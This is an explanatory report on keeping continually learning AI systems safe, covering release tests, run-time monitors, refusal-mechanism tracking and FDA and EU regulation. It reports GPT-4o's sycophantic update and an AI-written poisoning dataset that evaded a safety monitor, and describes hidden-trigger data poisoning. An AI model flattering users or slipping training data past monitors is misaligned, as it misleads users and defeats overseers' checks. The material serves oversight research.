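The problem also took time to become visible. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, recognized the problem by Sunday, and began withdrawing the update on Monday. On a five-hour cycle, about nine more versions would have reached users between Friday and Sunday, each trained on reactions to the previous one.

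OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with honesty, reliability or personality block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. These changes make the same failure less likely to recur. But pre-release testing missed the sycophancy because no test covered it, even though OpenAI had already discussed the problem internally. Faults that nobody has thought of will also have no tests.

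### Updates that keep the old name

Users cannot always tell from a model's name which version they have. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o under the same name in about a year by the time it withdrew the sycophantic version. It publicly described its safety testing for big new launches, and it tested for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, only in models that might be among the most capable. After the withdrawal, it committed to publishing the known limitations of smaller updates too.

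Some developers also report on models that are still in training. In *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe one such model from the coding company Cognition. They report that its current checkpoint scores 11% higher than the previous model on a programming benchmark, but acknowledge that it thinks too long and checks its own work too much. A programming score would give little evidence of whether the model's refusals had changed.

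### How errors accumulate over a year

A five-hour cycle allows at most 8,760/5 = 1,752 updates a year. If each update independently has a 0.1% chance of containing a fault that the gate misses, the chance of a year with no missed faults is about 17%.

A developer can keep the total chance of error at or below 5% by dividing it equally among the 1,752 updates, which allows each update a chance of 0.05/1,752, or about 0.003%. This works even if the errors are related, because the chance that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

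The stricter limit requires a larger sample. Suppose the developer wants to show that an update's true failure rate is at most one percentage point above the measured rate. Rearranging Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of test items:

N = ln(1/β) / (2 × 0.01²)

For a single update, N is about 15,000 when β, the accepted chance of error, is 5%. Lowering β to 0.05/1,752 raises N to about 52,000, which is only about 3.5 times as large because N depends on the logarithm of β.

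Dividing the 5% into 1,752 parts covers only one year. If the product has no end date, the developer can allow the nth update an error of 0.05/(n(n + 1)). These allowances add up to no more than 5% however many updates there are, but later updates need larger samples, and the 1,752nd would need about 90,000 items.

All these figures are for a single property on a single distribution of requests.

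### Small losses that add up

Jackson and colleagues describe their tests as a way to find out whether an update is worse than the previous version. A gate that compares each version only with the one before it can accept a long decline in small steps. Suppose CodeBot refuses 99% of malware requests in January, and each update lowers the rate by 0.05 percentage points. A gate that allows drops of up to 0.1 points will accept every update. After 200 updates, or about six weeks, CodeBot will refuse only 89%.

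Setting the tolerance to zero would not solve the problem, because each measurement includes chance variation. With 15,000 fresh requests for each version, the measured scores of two equally good versions will typically differ by about 0.1 points, so a real loss of 0.05 points would often go unnoticed.

If each update only has to be almost as good as the last version, quality can fall a little further at every step. The developer can prevent this by comparing every update with the January checkpoint, or by requiring a fixed minimum such as 98%. Whether the system meets the minimum depends only on its current state, so meeting it can serve as the invariant that a lasting certificate needs.

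A fixed reference needs some maintenance. Cursor regularly makes CursorBench harder so that it keeps up with what developers ask of the agent. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on the third edition and 52.2% on edition 3.1, although the model had presumably not become worse. To compare a new version with an old one after such a change, the model's developer has to keep the old checkpoint and run it on the new tests.

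### When a test set wears out

Hoeffding's inequality also requires fresh test items, and reusing the same ones gradually breaks this condition, even if nobody trains on them. Suppose a developer tests ten variants of an update on the same kind of 1,000-task sample, and each variant would solve 80% of real tasks. The best variant will score about 82% on average, by luck. If the developer chooses that variant for its score and reports the score, the result will overstate the variant's ability by about two points.

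The same thing can happen gradually over a year of updates. After a failed test, the developer changes the rewards or the data, and the next version fits those particular test items a little better. Chan warns that models continually evaluated on the same tests may overfit to them, especially if the results become part of the learning signal.

It is possible to reuse a test set safely, but the set has to be very large. Suppose nothing about the test results influences later updates except whether each version passed. There are then at most 2^1752 versions that the year's results could lead to. An allowance that covers all of them at once, with the same one-point margin and 5% total error, requires

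(1,752 × ln 2 + ln 20) / (2 × 0.01²)

or about 6.1 million items, and every update must run on all of them. With fresh items each time, an update needs only 52,000, but the developer has to write or collect about 92 million over the year. The figure for reuse is a worst case, and a smaller set may be enough in practice. It also stops applying as soon as someone reads the failed items and uses them to decide what to fix.

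Test items can reach the training data by accident too. Cursor built CursorBench from its own engineers' work partly because public benchmarks often leak into training sets. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, an earlier snapshot of the company's code was accidentally included in that model's training, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. Cursor left the score out of its results, removed the code from the data for future models and began a larger revision of the benchmark.

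### The cost of full tests, and separate versions for each user

Software can put 52,000 short questions to a model in five hours, at about three a second. But much of a full evaluation takes longer. Red teams need days to find new attacks, and some failures, like the one that appeared after 60 rounds of customer service, may only show up in long simulated histories. Chan concludes that current evaluation methods are too expensive to run continually.

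A developer could run quick tests on every update and the full set once a week. Users would then receive about 33 versions between full evaluations.

Chan suggests metamorphic testing as one less demanding method that might still work. It checks whether a model gives the same answer when an irrelevant detail of the question changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey the same traffic laws by day and by night. The tester does not need to know the laws, so the test remains valid when they change, which suits a system that is supposed to learn new answers. However, a CodeBot that wrote malware for everyone would pass a test of whether it treats all users alike. Chan does not expect such methods to be sufficient and notes that researchers have not yet applied them to continual learning.

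Everything so far assumes one sequence of versions for all users. Chan also considers a future in which every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute, for a total of about 263 million updates a year. Keeping the total error at 5% would raise the sample for each update only to about 112,000 items, but the 500 gates together would have to run about 56 million items every minute.

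Separate versions also make A/B tests much less useful. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 82% in the share of edits that users keep, a developer needs about 6,000 edits from each version. Cursor can collect that many quickly from its whole user base. A programmer who receives 50 edits a day would need about eight months to supply both sets, and the model would have changed again by then. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. An organisation would supply more edits than one programmer but far fewer than the whole user base.

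Stored memory causes a milder form of the same problem. When a developer updates everyone's weights at once, the new checkpoint runs with different stored notes in each account. OpenAI found cases in which a user's stored memories made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory did so in general. Pre-release tests that run each checkpoint with an empty memory would miss problems that depend on what a user has stored.

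### Screening the data instead

Another way to reduce the cost is to filter out harmful material before the model learns from it. xAI, for instance, used automated checks to remove problematic examples when it trained Grok 4.6. A similar filter could screen users' interactions before each update, but it would have to recognise harmful data, which can be difficult even for a careful reviewer.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned but would pass a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded. The researchers deliberately made the contest one-sided, the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences, and an outside attacker might not get to practise against it. Still, a fixed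 filter has the same weakness as a fixed test set, because anyone who can try it repeatedly can learn what it misses.

Data can also be harmless in one training set and harmful in another. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, all for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never on the other prompts they tried.

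Their explanation is that training on the first set need not connect German with the name. Every example has both the name and the number task, so the model can link the hidden influence to the task instead. The ordinary lists have the task without the influence, so only the name distinguishes the examples that have it. The effect also occurs with more serious traits. In an experiment with examples of reward hacking, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers from about 7% to 16% under one system prompt but did not change it under a normal one.

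Clarke and colleagues trained on both kinds of data together, so it is uncertain whether the same thing would happen if the clean examples arrived in a later update. If it did, a gate could miss it at every stage. A filter would find only numbers in the lists. The model would answer in English when tested after the first update, and also after the second unless a test prompt mentioned Michael.

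## Checking at run time and returning to a tested version

Checking a system as it runs may still stop a fault that has passed every release test. Compiler guards work this way, and control engineers use a similar method, called run-time assurance, for aircraft and industrial machinery. An unverified controller operates the machine while a verified monitor checks its behavior. If the monitor detects a problem, a simple verified controller takes over while recovery is still possible.

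### The Simplex architecture

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture so that factories could change their control software without stopping production. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a demonstration in which a computer balanced an inverted pendulum. Audience members could rewrite the control program while it ran and insert any bugs they liked. Their changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

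Sha explains the idea with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly but can't verify a faster one. They let the fast program reorder the list but not add, delete or change items, and then check in a single pass that the result is in order. If the fast program gets the order wrong or runs out of time, the slow one sorts the list. The final result is correct whatever does the fast sorting, even a person. An adapting language model could also do the fast sorting, and nothing it learned would affect the guarantee.

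In a control system, it is often impossible to tell whether a command is correct. The Simplex monitor instead checks whether the simple controller could still recover after the command, and rejects the command if it might not. The states from which the simple controller can recover are called the *recoverable set*.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the 747. Those laws had been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

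The guarantee holds only if the unverified software has no way to corrupt the monitor or the simple controller. The simple controller must also act on time and work despite every fault the engineers have agreed to allow for.

### When the monitor has to brake

Suppose a learned controller is driving a car at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. The fallback is to brake, which slows the car at b = 5 m/s². At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the braking distance is v²/(2b), or 40 metres.

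A monitor that waited until the car was 40 metres away would act too late. Suppose it checks the car every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to respond, for a total delay τ of up to 0.3 seconds. The worst thing the learned controller can do in that time is accelerate at the engine's limit, say a = 3 m/s². The car may therefore need a distance of

D(v) = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)² / 2b

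At 20 m/s, the car could travel 6.1 metres during the delay, reach 20.9 m/s and then need 43.7 metres to stop. The monitor should therefore let the learned controller continue only if d is at least 49.8 metres. With a threshold of 40 metres, the car could hit the obstacle at about 36 km/h.

If a check succeeds, the car will still have room to stop at the next check, whatever the learned controller does in between. If the next check fails, the monitor brakes while there is still enough room. "The brakes can still stop the car" is therefore an invariant, as long as it is true at the start. The proof uses only the engine's maximum acceleration, so it still holds if the learned controller changes after every trip or an attacker replaces it.

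The argument depends on the brakes and the road. If rain reduced b to 3 m/s², the car would need 78.9 metres to stop. A monitor that still used 49.8 metres could let the car hit the obstacle at about 48 km/h.

### Shields for learning agents

In reinforcement learning, a shield is a monitor that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent that learns to save energy while filling a 100-litre hot water tank. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

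The tank must never overflow or run dry. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because up to 6 litres could enter before the valve could close again. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could leave in the three seconds after the valve closes.

Software finds these limits by treating the problem as a game against an opponent who chooses the worst possible flows. It looks for every state from which the valve can always keep the tank safe, and the shield allows only actions that lead to such states. The game for the tank has 602 states, and the software computed the shield in less than a second.

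The shield doesn't depend on how the agent learns. In a driving simulation, an unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of its training, while the shielded agent never crashed. But the shield has to stay on after training, because an agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions if the shield always replaces them with safe ones.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) describes agents that learned with a shield and then had it removed. When the researchers phased the shield out gradually, the agents performed about as well as shielded ones, but only agents with a shield had a formal guarantee.

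The main drawback, according to Alshiekh and colleagues, is that someone must supply at least a rough model of when each action is unsafe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that generates this model automatically for small grid worlds, such as one with a slippery cliff above lava, because the worlds are themselves computer programs. Nobody has a comparable model of a software team or a conversation, and Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that shielding does not transfer cleanly to general-purpose AI models.

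### NASA's learning flight controller

In 2006, NASA tested a neural network that adjusted the controls of a modified F-15 fighter during flight to compensate for damage. If a monitor detected a problem, the aircraft returned to its conventional control laws.

The engineers worried most about a "hardover", a sudden, sustained command to move a control surface as far as it would go. Larson, Burken and colleagues describe two monitors for this fault in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*. The first disengaged the network when the aircraft's acceleration passed a limit. In one test it did so at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum still took the acceleration to about 10.5 g, so the fault had to be detected earlier.

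The second monitor, the "floating limiter", monitored the network's commands instead of the aircraft's response. Commands could change quickly within a moving window. If they kept reaching the window's edge, the limiter slowed their changes, signalled the network to stop learning and, after a fraction of a second, disengaged it. In the same test, the limiter kept the acceleration to about 2.3 g.

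The evidence for the limiter came from simulation, not a proof. For a manoeuvre lasting 20 seconds, the engineers ran 40 simulations, starting the hardover half a second later each time. If a simulated fault produced more than 80% of the load the airframe was designed for, they did not fly the test unless further analysis cleared it.

Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the limiter worked well in flight, though aggressive flying sometimes triggered it. The limiter did not ensure that the network learned anything useful. Two pilots rated the aircraft's handling in close formation, with part of the tail locked two degrees from its normal position, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Once the network was learning, one pilot's rating for precise tracking improved from 3 to 2, while the other's worsened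 from 3 to 4 for pitch and to 7 for sideways control.

The fallback also limited what the engineers could test. They did not try larger tail failures, because a sudden return to conventional control would have jolted the aircraft too much.

### What a language-model system has instead

The table compares the braking example with CodeBot.

| Part | Car | CodeBot |
|---|---|---|
| State the monitor measures | Distance and speed | Notes, weights and outputs, with no known formula for how close they are to causing harm |
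| Recoverable set | Enough room to brake | Known only for some actions, such as edits that a developer can discard |
| Fallback | Brakes | Refusing, asking a person or restoring an earlier version |
| Limit on change during the delay | Maximum acceleration | No proven limit on how much one update can change behaviour |

#### Permissions

Fixed permissions come closest to a Simplex guarantee. Suppose CodeBot can edit only a separate copy of the team's code, in an environment with no network access. Developers can discard the copy at any time, so they can recover from any edit, whatever CodeBot has learned. Merging the code into the product, sending an email or deleting the only copy of a database may be impossible to reverse, so a check has to come before those actions.

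Hospitals already have devices that work on this principle. Sha describes an infusion pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers by pressing a button. Nobody can verify what a patient will do, so the pump must be safe even if the patient presses the button too often.

#### Output filters

An output filter resembles the check on the sorted list, except that it makes mistakes, and its error rate depends on what the model produces. Suppose that in January, 1 in 10,000 of CodeBot's suggestions is harmful and the filter catches 95% of those. Five harmful suggestions per million then get through. By March, 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and the unchanged filter catches only 60% because CodeBot has learned new kinds of code. Now 400 per million get through, 80 times as many.

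A filter can also become too strict. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a monitor tuned on the released version may keep flagging inputs the system has since learned to handle. They still recommend filters for properties that learning does not affect, such as whether a reply contains toxic language.

NASA engineers had a similar problem with a model that predicted loads on the F-15's structure. They wanted to use it as an onboard monitor, but it needed too much memory. According to Bomben and colleagues, it also would not have been accurate enough, since the team had to adjust its limits after comparing its predictions with flight measurements.

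#### Drift thresholds

Barez suggests requiring a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version evaluators tested, and automatically re-evaluating it if it moves too far. As with the car, the threshold has to allow for delay.

Suppose CodeBot must refuse at least 97% of malware requests, and no update can lower its refusal rate by more than 0.05 percentage points. CodeBot updates every five hours, and the developer tests it every 20 updates, or about every four days. Restoring an earlier version can take as long as five more updates. The refusal rate could therefore fall by 25 × 0.05 = 1.25 points between a successful test and the restoration, so the alarm threshold must be 98.25%, plus an allowance for sampling error.

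The weakness is the limit of 0.05 points. The engine limits the car's acceleration, but an ordinary update rule does not limit changes in behaviour. The customer service agent that Shao and colleagues studied was stable for 60 rounds before its safety collapsed, so a threshold based on its earlier rate of change would have been far too low.

Measuring how far the weights have moved would be easier, but the measurement is useful only if someone has proved how much a weight change of that size can alter the system's behaviour.

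Pacchiardi and colleagues also propose "circuit-breakers" that pause or reverse learning when a system's behaviour becomes hard to predict. Pausing, the milder response, prevents further learning but leaves any harmful change in place. NASA's floating limiter paused learning before it disengaged the network.

### Restoring an earlier version

Restoring a checkpoint changes only the AI system, whereas the brakes in the example act on the car. Code that CodeBot has already merged stays in the product. If that code leaked passwords, removing the code would not make them secret again. When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it could not reverse decisions that people had already made on the model's advice.

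To repair such damage, developers need a log of what each version did. Barez proposes a different kind of record, detailed logs of what a model learns after release, which could help investigators find when its behaviour changed.

Stored memory is easier to restore than the outside world, but a developer must know how far back to go. Suppose CodeBot saved a note 45 days ago to skip the integration tests, and the developer keeps daily backups for 30 days. Every backup contains the note. Deleting the note may not be enough either, because CodeBot could have copied the advice into a weekly summary. The developer would need to know which notes CodeBot used to write others. Clearing the whole store avoids this problem but also deletes everything useful.

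A restored system may also learn the same thing again. If its users and update rule are unchanged, CodeBot could write the bad note a second time. To prevent this, the developer has to change the update rule, filter the experience the system learns from, or stop the learning. SafeJIT uses a simple version of the last option when it stops compiling a function that keeps deoptimising.

The January checkpoint may also work badly with the March version of the product. Sha and colleagues reduce this kind of risk in Simplex by changing controllers in stages. The new controller first receives live inputs while the system ignores its outputs, and it takes over only after those outputs have settled. If the switch fails, the system can return to the previous controller. A developer could test January's checkpoint with March's notes in the same way.

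Even so, the checkpoint would be a weaker fallback than Simplex requires. It has as many weights as the adapted version and is just as hard to understand. Evaluators have tested it, but nobody has proved that it will behave safely.

### Tracking the mechanisms behind refusal

Barez suggests checking that the features behind refusals are still present after each update, which might provide the measurement that run-time assurance lacks. Barez compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected to its wheels while its engine modifies itself.

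Such a check might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changes. But it works only if developers can find the same features again after an update and those features reliably predict behaviour. Studies from 2026 give mixed evidence on both points.

One candidate is the *refusal direction*. Researchers record a model's activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, average each group, and subtract the second average from the first to get a vector. The angle between the vectors computed before and after an update measures how much the model's internal response to harmful prompts has changed.

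Some results support using this angle as a warning. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that training on harmful examples turned similar directions by an average of 54.4°. The probability that a model began its answer with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92, depending on the model, to 0.03–0.07. With a defence that preserved more refusals, the directions turned by only 20.4°. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also found that the internal representations behind refusal drifted and became distorted as fine-tuning weakened safety.

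In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) found a case in which the angle would have been misleading. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on programming, German summaries and science questions, one task after another, and compared two ways of keeping the models safe. One method mixed examples of good answers, including refusals of harmful requests, into the training data. The other penalised the model for departing from the original model's output probabilities on the same examples.

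On Mistral, the first method reduced compliance with harmful requests by an average of 51.1 percentage points from the original model's level, compared with 5.4 points for the second. But the first method also turned the refusal direction more, so an alarm based on the angle would have been more likely to flag the model that complied less with harmful requests. The alarm would have been partly right, because that model also refused far more harmless requests that looked suspicious, by 53.4 points on one test.

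The Llama models trained with the first method mostly continued to refuse after the researchers removed the refusal direction from their activations. Their refusals must have depended partly on something else, which a monitor of that direction would not detect.

Researchers have also looked for refusal *circuits*, small groups of connected units inside a network. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found such circuits in three models that had not yet had safety training, each containing less than 1% of its model's parameters. A circuit running alone refused every harmful request in one test, and removing it from the model nearly eliminated refusals.

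They then followed the circuit in Llama-3-8B through the early stages of safety training. The circuits found at successive checkpoints overlapped by 98% at first, but by 78% after 20 checkpoints. Separate searches of the same checkpoint found circuits that overlapped by only 26% on average, so a low overlap may reflect a different search rather than a change in the model. A model may also continue to refuse after losing the circuit developers are watching, because another circuit can produce the same behavior.

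These measurements come from deliberate training, not from a product learning from its users. They also do not identify a recoverable set, because researchers have not shown that every model with the chosen feature intact behaves safely. Until they do, a change in the feature is better used as a reason to run the full tests, and an unchanged feature does not justify skipping them.

Knowledge of these mechanisms might also make repairs more precise. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the refusal direction from the original model into the weights of a fine-tuned one. This could restore refusals without discarding everything the model has learned since. But the repaired weights would match neither January's version nor March's, so evaluators would have to test them before users received them.

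## How regulators approve products that change after release

Manufacturers of medical devices and aircraft often need a regulator's permission before they change a product that people already use. Most AI developers don't need such permission, though some newer rules require them to report certain changes or repeat their assessments. Some rules cover a single version of a product, while others cover a range of permitted changes or the procedure a developer follows when making a change.

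### One version at a time

Aviation regulators approve a specific aircraft design, and the manufacturer needs approval to change it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency followed this principle in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which covers models trained before installation and excludes models that learn in operation. SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, drafted their joint machine learning standard, ARP6983/ED-324, with the same limit.

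Learning in operation is hard to fit into this system because the evidence concerns a fixed design. Engineers test a trained model against its requirements, then check that the installed copy behaves the same way. If the model kept learning, neither result would still apply to it, and 200 aircraft of one type could soon have 200 different models. A manufacturer can still collect flight data, retrain the model on the ground and seek approval for the new version. NASA's learning controller flew on a research aircraft that was not certified to carry passengers.

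The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally evaluated a medical device at one point in time and expected it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A manufacturer that wants to make a significant change generally has to submit the device again.

### The FDA's change plans

In December 2022, Congress wrote another option into law. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its device and, if the FDA authorises both, make the changes in the plan without asking again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, describes what a plan for an AI device should contain. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan may be selling its device illegally.

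One of the guidance's hypothetical devices is a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. Its manufacturer wants fewer false alarms. The plan would have three parts:

- The *description of modifications* states what will change and by how much. The manufacturer will retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms, while its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within a set margin of the original device's.
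- The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. It sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

The protocol works as a release gate that a regulator has reviewed. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the previous version, which guards against small declines adding up over many versions. If a manufacturer cannot resolve a version's test failure, it must record the failure and leave the device unchanged.

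#### What falls outside a plan

A plan must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The table lists some examples from the guidance.

| Device | Change allowed under the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Fewer false alarms without an unacceptable loss of sensitivity | Predicting instability before it begins |
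| Skin lesion software | Use on more phones whose cameras meet a minimum standard | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or by patients themselves |
| Ventilator software | Retraining for one group of patients at particular sites | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the plan's |
| Feeding tube software | Detecting more misplaced tubes | Detecting collapsed lungs on the same X-rays |

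In the patient monitor example, the manufacturer follows the protocol and then discovers that the retrained model can also predict emergencies. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer cannot advertise this ability without a new submission. The limits of what a plan covers are fairly clear for a device with one purpose, but they would be much harder to define for a general assistant, which people use for thousands of purposes its developer never listed.

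Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission too, so the manufacturer cannot use the plan to loosen its own pass marks. Similarly, a proof about an update rule does not cover an update that changes the rule.

#### Automatic and local updates

The guidance also covers devices that update themselves. Manufacturers must state in the plan whether software makes the changes automatically or people take part, and how often changes will occur, from once a year or less to continuously. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates but notes that they are more complex. It suggests manufacturers define "boundaries or guardrails" for them.

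Updates can also differ between hospitals or patients. For example, the manufacturer of the ventilator software installs the retrained model only at the sites it suits. When updates differ, manufacturers must state in the plan which local conditions justify a different version, and they should use the labelling to tell users about changes specific to their site.

In practice, self-updating devices have been rare or absent. An FDA official said the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, Healthcare Dive reported in late 2024. *AEGIS*, an October 2026 article on governing medical AI, still describes AI devices on the market as generally locked after authorisation.

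### One device and its second version

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, analyses CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Doctors use its yes-or-no result, along with other evidence, before turning to invasive tests such as a biopsy. The FDA authorised Fibresolve in 2024. According to FDA records, the agency received Imvaria's application to add a change plan on June 30, 2025, and cleared it on November 7.

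The FDA's public summary (2025) lists three permitted kinds of change: a new model architecture, new training data, and additional inputs such as age, sex and lung function tests. Any new version must perform about as well as the previous one by the statistical standards of the original tests.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Imvaria's chief executive, describes the second version. It combines the original model with another that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1 alone.

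The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Of the 83 who had the disease, version 1 identified 34 and version 2 identified 37. Of the 217 who did not, version 1 wrongly flagged 29 and version 2 wrongly flagged 26. These differences could easily be due to chance, but the plan required only evidence that neither sensitivity nor specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly clears) had fallen by more than 10 percentage points.

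Ten points is a wide margin for a device that detects 41% of cases. If each version only had to come within ten points of the previous one, two updates could reduce sensitivity to just over 21%. Fixed minimums prevent this by also requiring each version to show a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%.

Using the same patients for both versions made the comparison more precise. But these patients' records date from 2005 to 2018, so the test could miss a problem caused by newer scanners or a change in who gets scanned. For this reason, the FDA asks manufacturers how they will add newer data or replace old data. The test would also become less reliable if Imvaria kept choosing updates by their results on these patients.

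Each release of Fibresolve is a fixed product that does not learn from its users. For the new release, Imvaria trained the new part on the same group of patients as version 1 and tested the result. Under the plan, Imvaria did not have to make another submission.

### How manufacturers use the plans

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found plans for only 43, or 5.4%. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, the researchers concluded that manufacturers with different levels of experience could generally obtain a plan, so some unidentified factor must be discouraging its use. Public documents for 72% of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an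 impact assessment and a way to notify users.

The use of predetermined change control plans is growing in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* (2026) covers 34 radiology AI devices with such plans, 22 of which the FDA cleared in 2025. Most of the permitted changes involve retraining on new data, supporting more equipment or improving the algorithm. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. The full plans may include these, but a hospital cannot tell from the summaries when a manufacturer would respond to a decline in performance.

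### Planned learning under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act similarly exempts foreseen changes from reassessment. Before selling a high-risk AI system, such as one that ranks job applicants, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*, which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

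Article 43(4), which myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* reproduces, says that a change to a high-risk system that continues to learn after release, or to its performance, is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* confirms that this covers systems that automatically adapt how they carry out their functions. Unlike American device law, the exemption was written specifically for continued learning.

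*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must describe the changes. The provider of a hiring system that learns from recruiters' decisions might write that "rankings will adapt to employers' preferences," which would permit almost anything. Or it might commit to retraining the system monthly and discarding any version whose selection rates for equally qualified men and women differ by more than two percentage points on a fixed test. Only the second description would let an outsider determine whether a change was allowed. For a small enough model, the provider could even define a certified region of weights.

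For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so a vague description may get no outside review before release. Article 15 separately requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate biased feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible. In the hiring example, such a loop could form if the system learned from the careers of people it had helped select but had no data on how rejected applicants would have performed.

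The definition causes more difficulty for companies that build on general-purpose models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* calls it vague and notes that these companies may struggle to work out which obligations they have. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) includes the case of a general-purpose system that gains agentic capabilities while in use in a high-risk field. The model's weights may stay the same, but the system can now act where it previously only gave advice.

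The Act originally scheduled its main high-risk requirements for August 2026, and for August 2027 where AI is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. A separate proposal would introduce change plans into EU medical device law. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) cautions that the plans would help only with changes a manufacturer can anticipate when it applies, and that manufacturers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate them.

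### When a general-purpose model changes

The high-risk rules apply to systems with particular uses. For general-purpose models, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that might pose systemic risks, including the reasons they consider those risks acceptable.

A developer must update the report when it has reason to believe something has seriously weakened this justification. Possible causes include new capabilities from further training, access to new tools, and a major change in how people use the model. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed.

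Giving a model new tools can require a new assessment, just as changing its weights can. But the requirement to finish the assessment first fits changes that a developer decides to make and then releases. If a model's weights changed with every conversation, there would be no obvious time to assess each change beforehand. The developer could instead treat the learning method as the change and assess that before turning it on.

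California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers decide for themselves whether a modification is substantial, though large developers must explain how they decide. If a developer updates a model every five hours, each update might seem too small to count.

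A cumulative trigger would address this problem. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since revised, required a comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated, even if no single improvement was large. A similar rule for stored experience could require new tests after, for example, every 1,000 sessions.

### When users change the model

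*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), a Lawfare article, argues that continual learning could undermine these laws more fundamentally. The AI Act and SB 53 identify the models that need the most oversight by the computing power used to train them. If a model gains abilities from its users after release, its original training becomes a poorer guide to what it can do. If models learn separately from each user, there could be at least as many models as users. Wilf-Townsend writes that this "could be the nail in the coffin" for rules that target particular models.

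Some legal scholars would regulate the company instead of the model. Wilf-Townsend sees a difficulty with this too, because people outside the company may change a model after release. AI developers currently understand their models best and have the most control over them, but if models learn in use, some of that control could pass to people who understand them much less.

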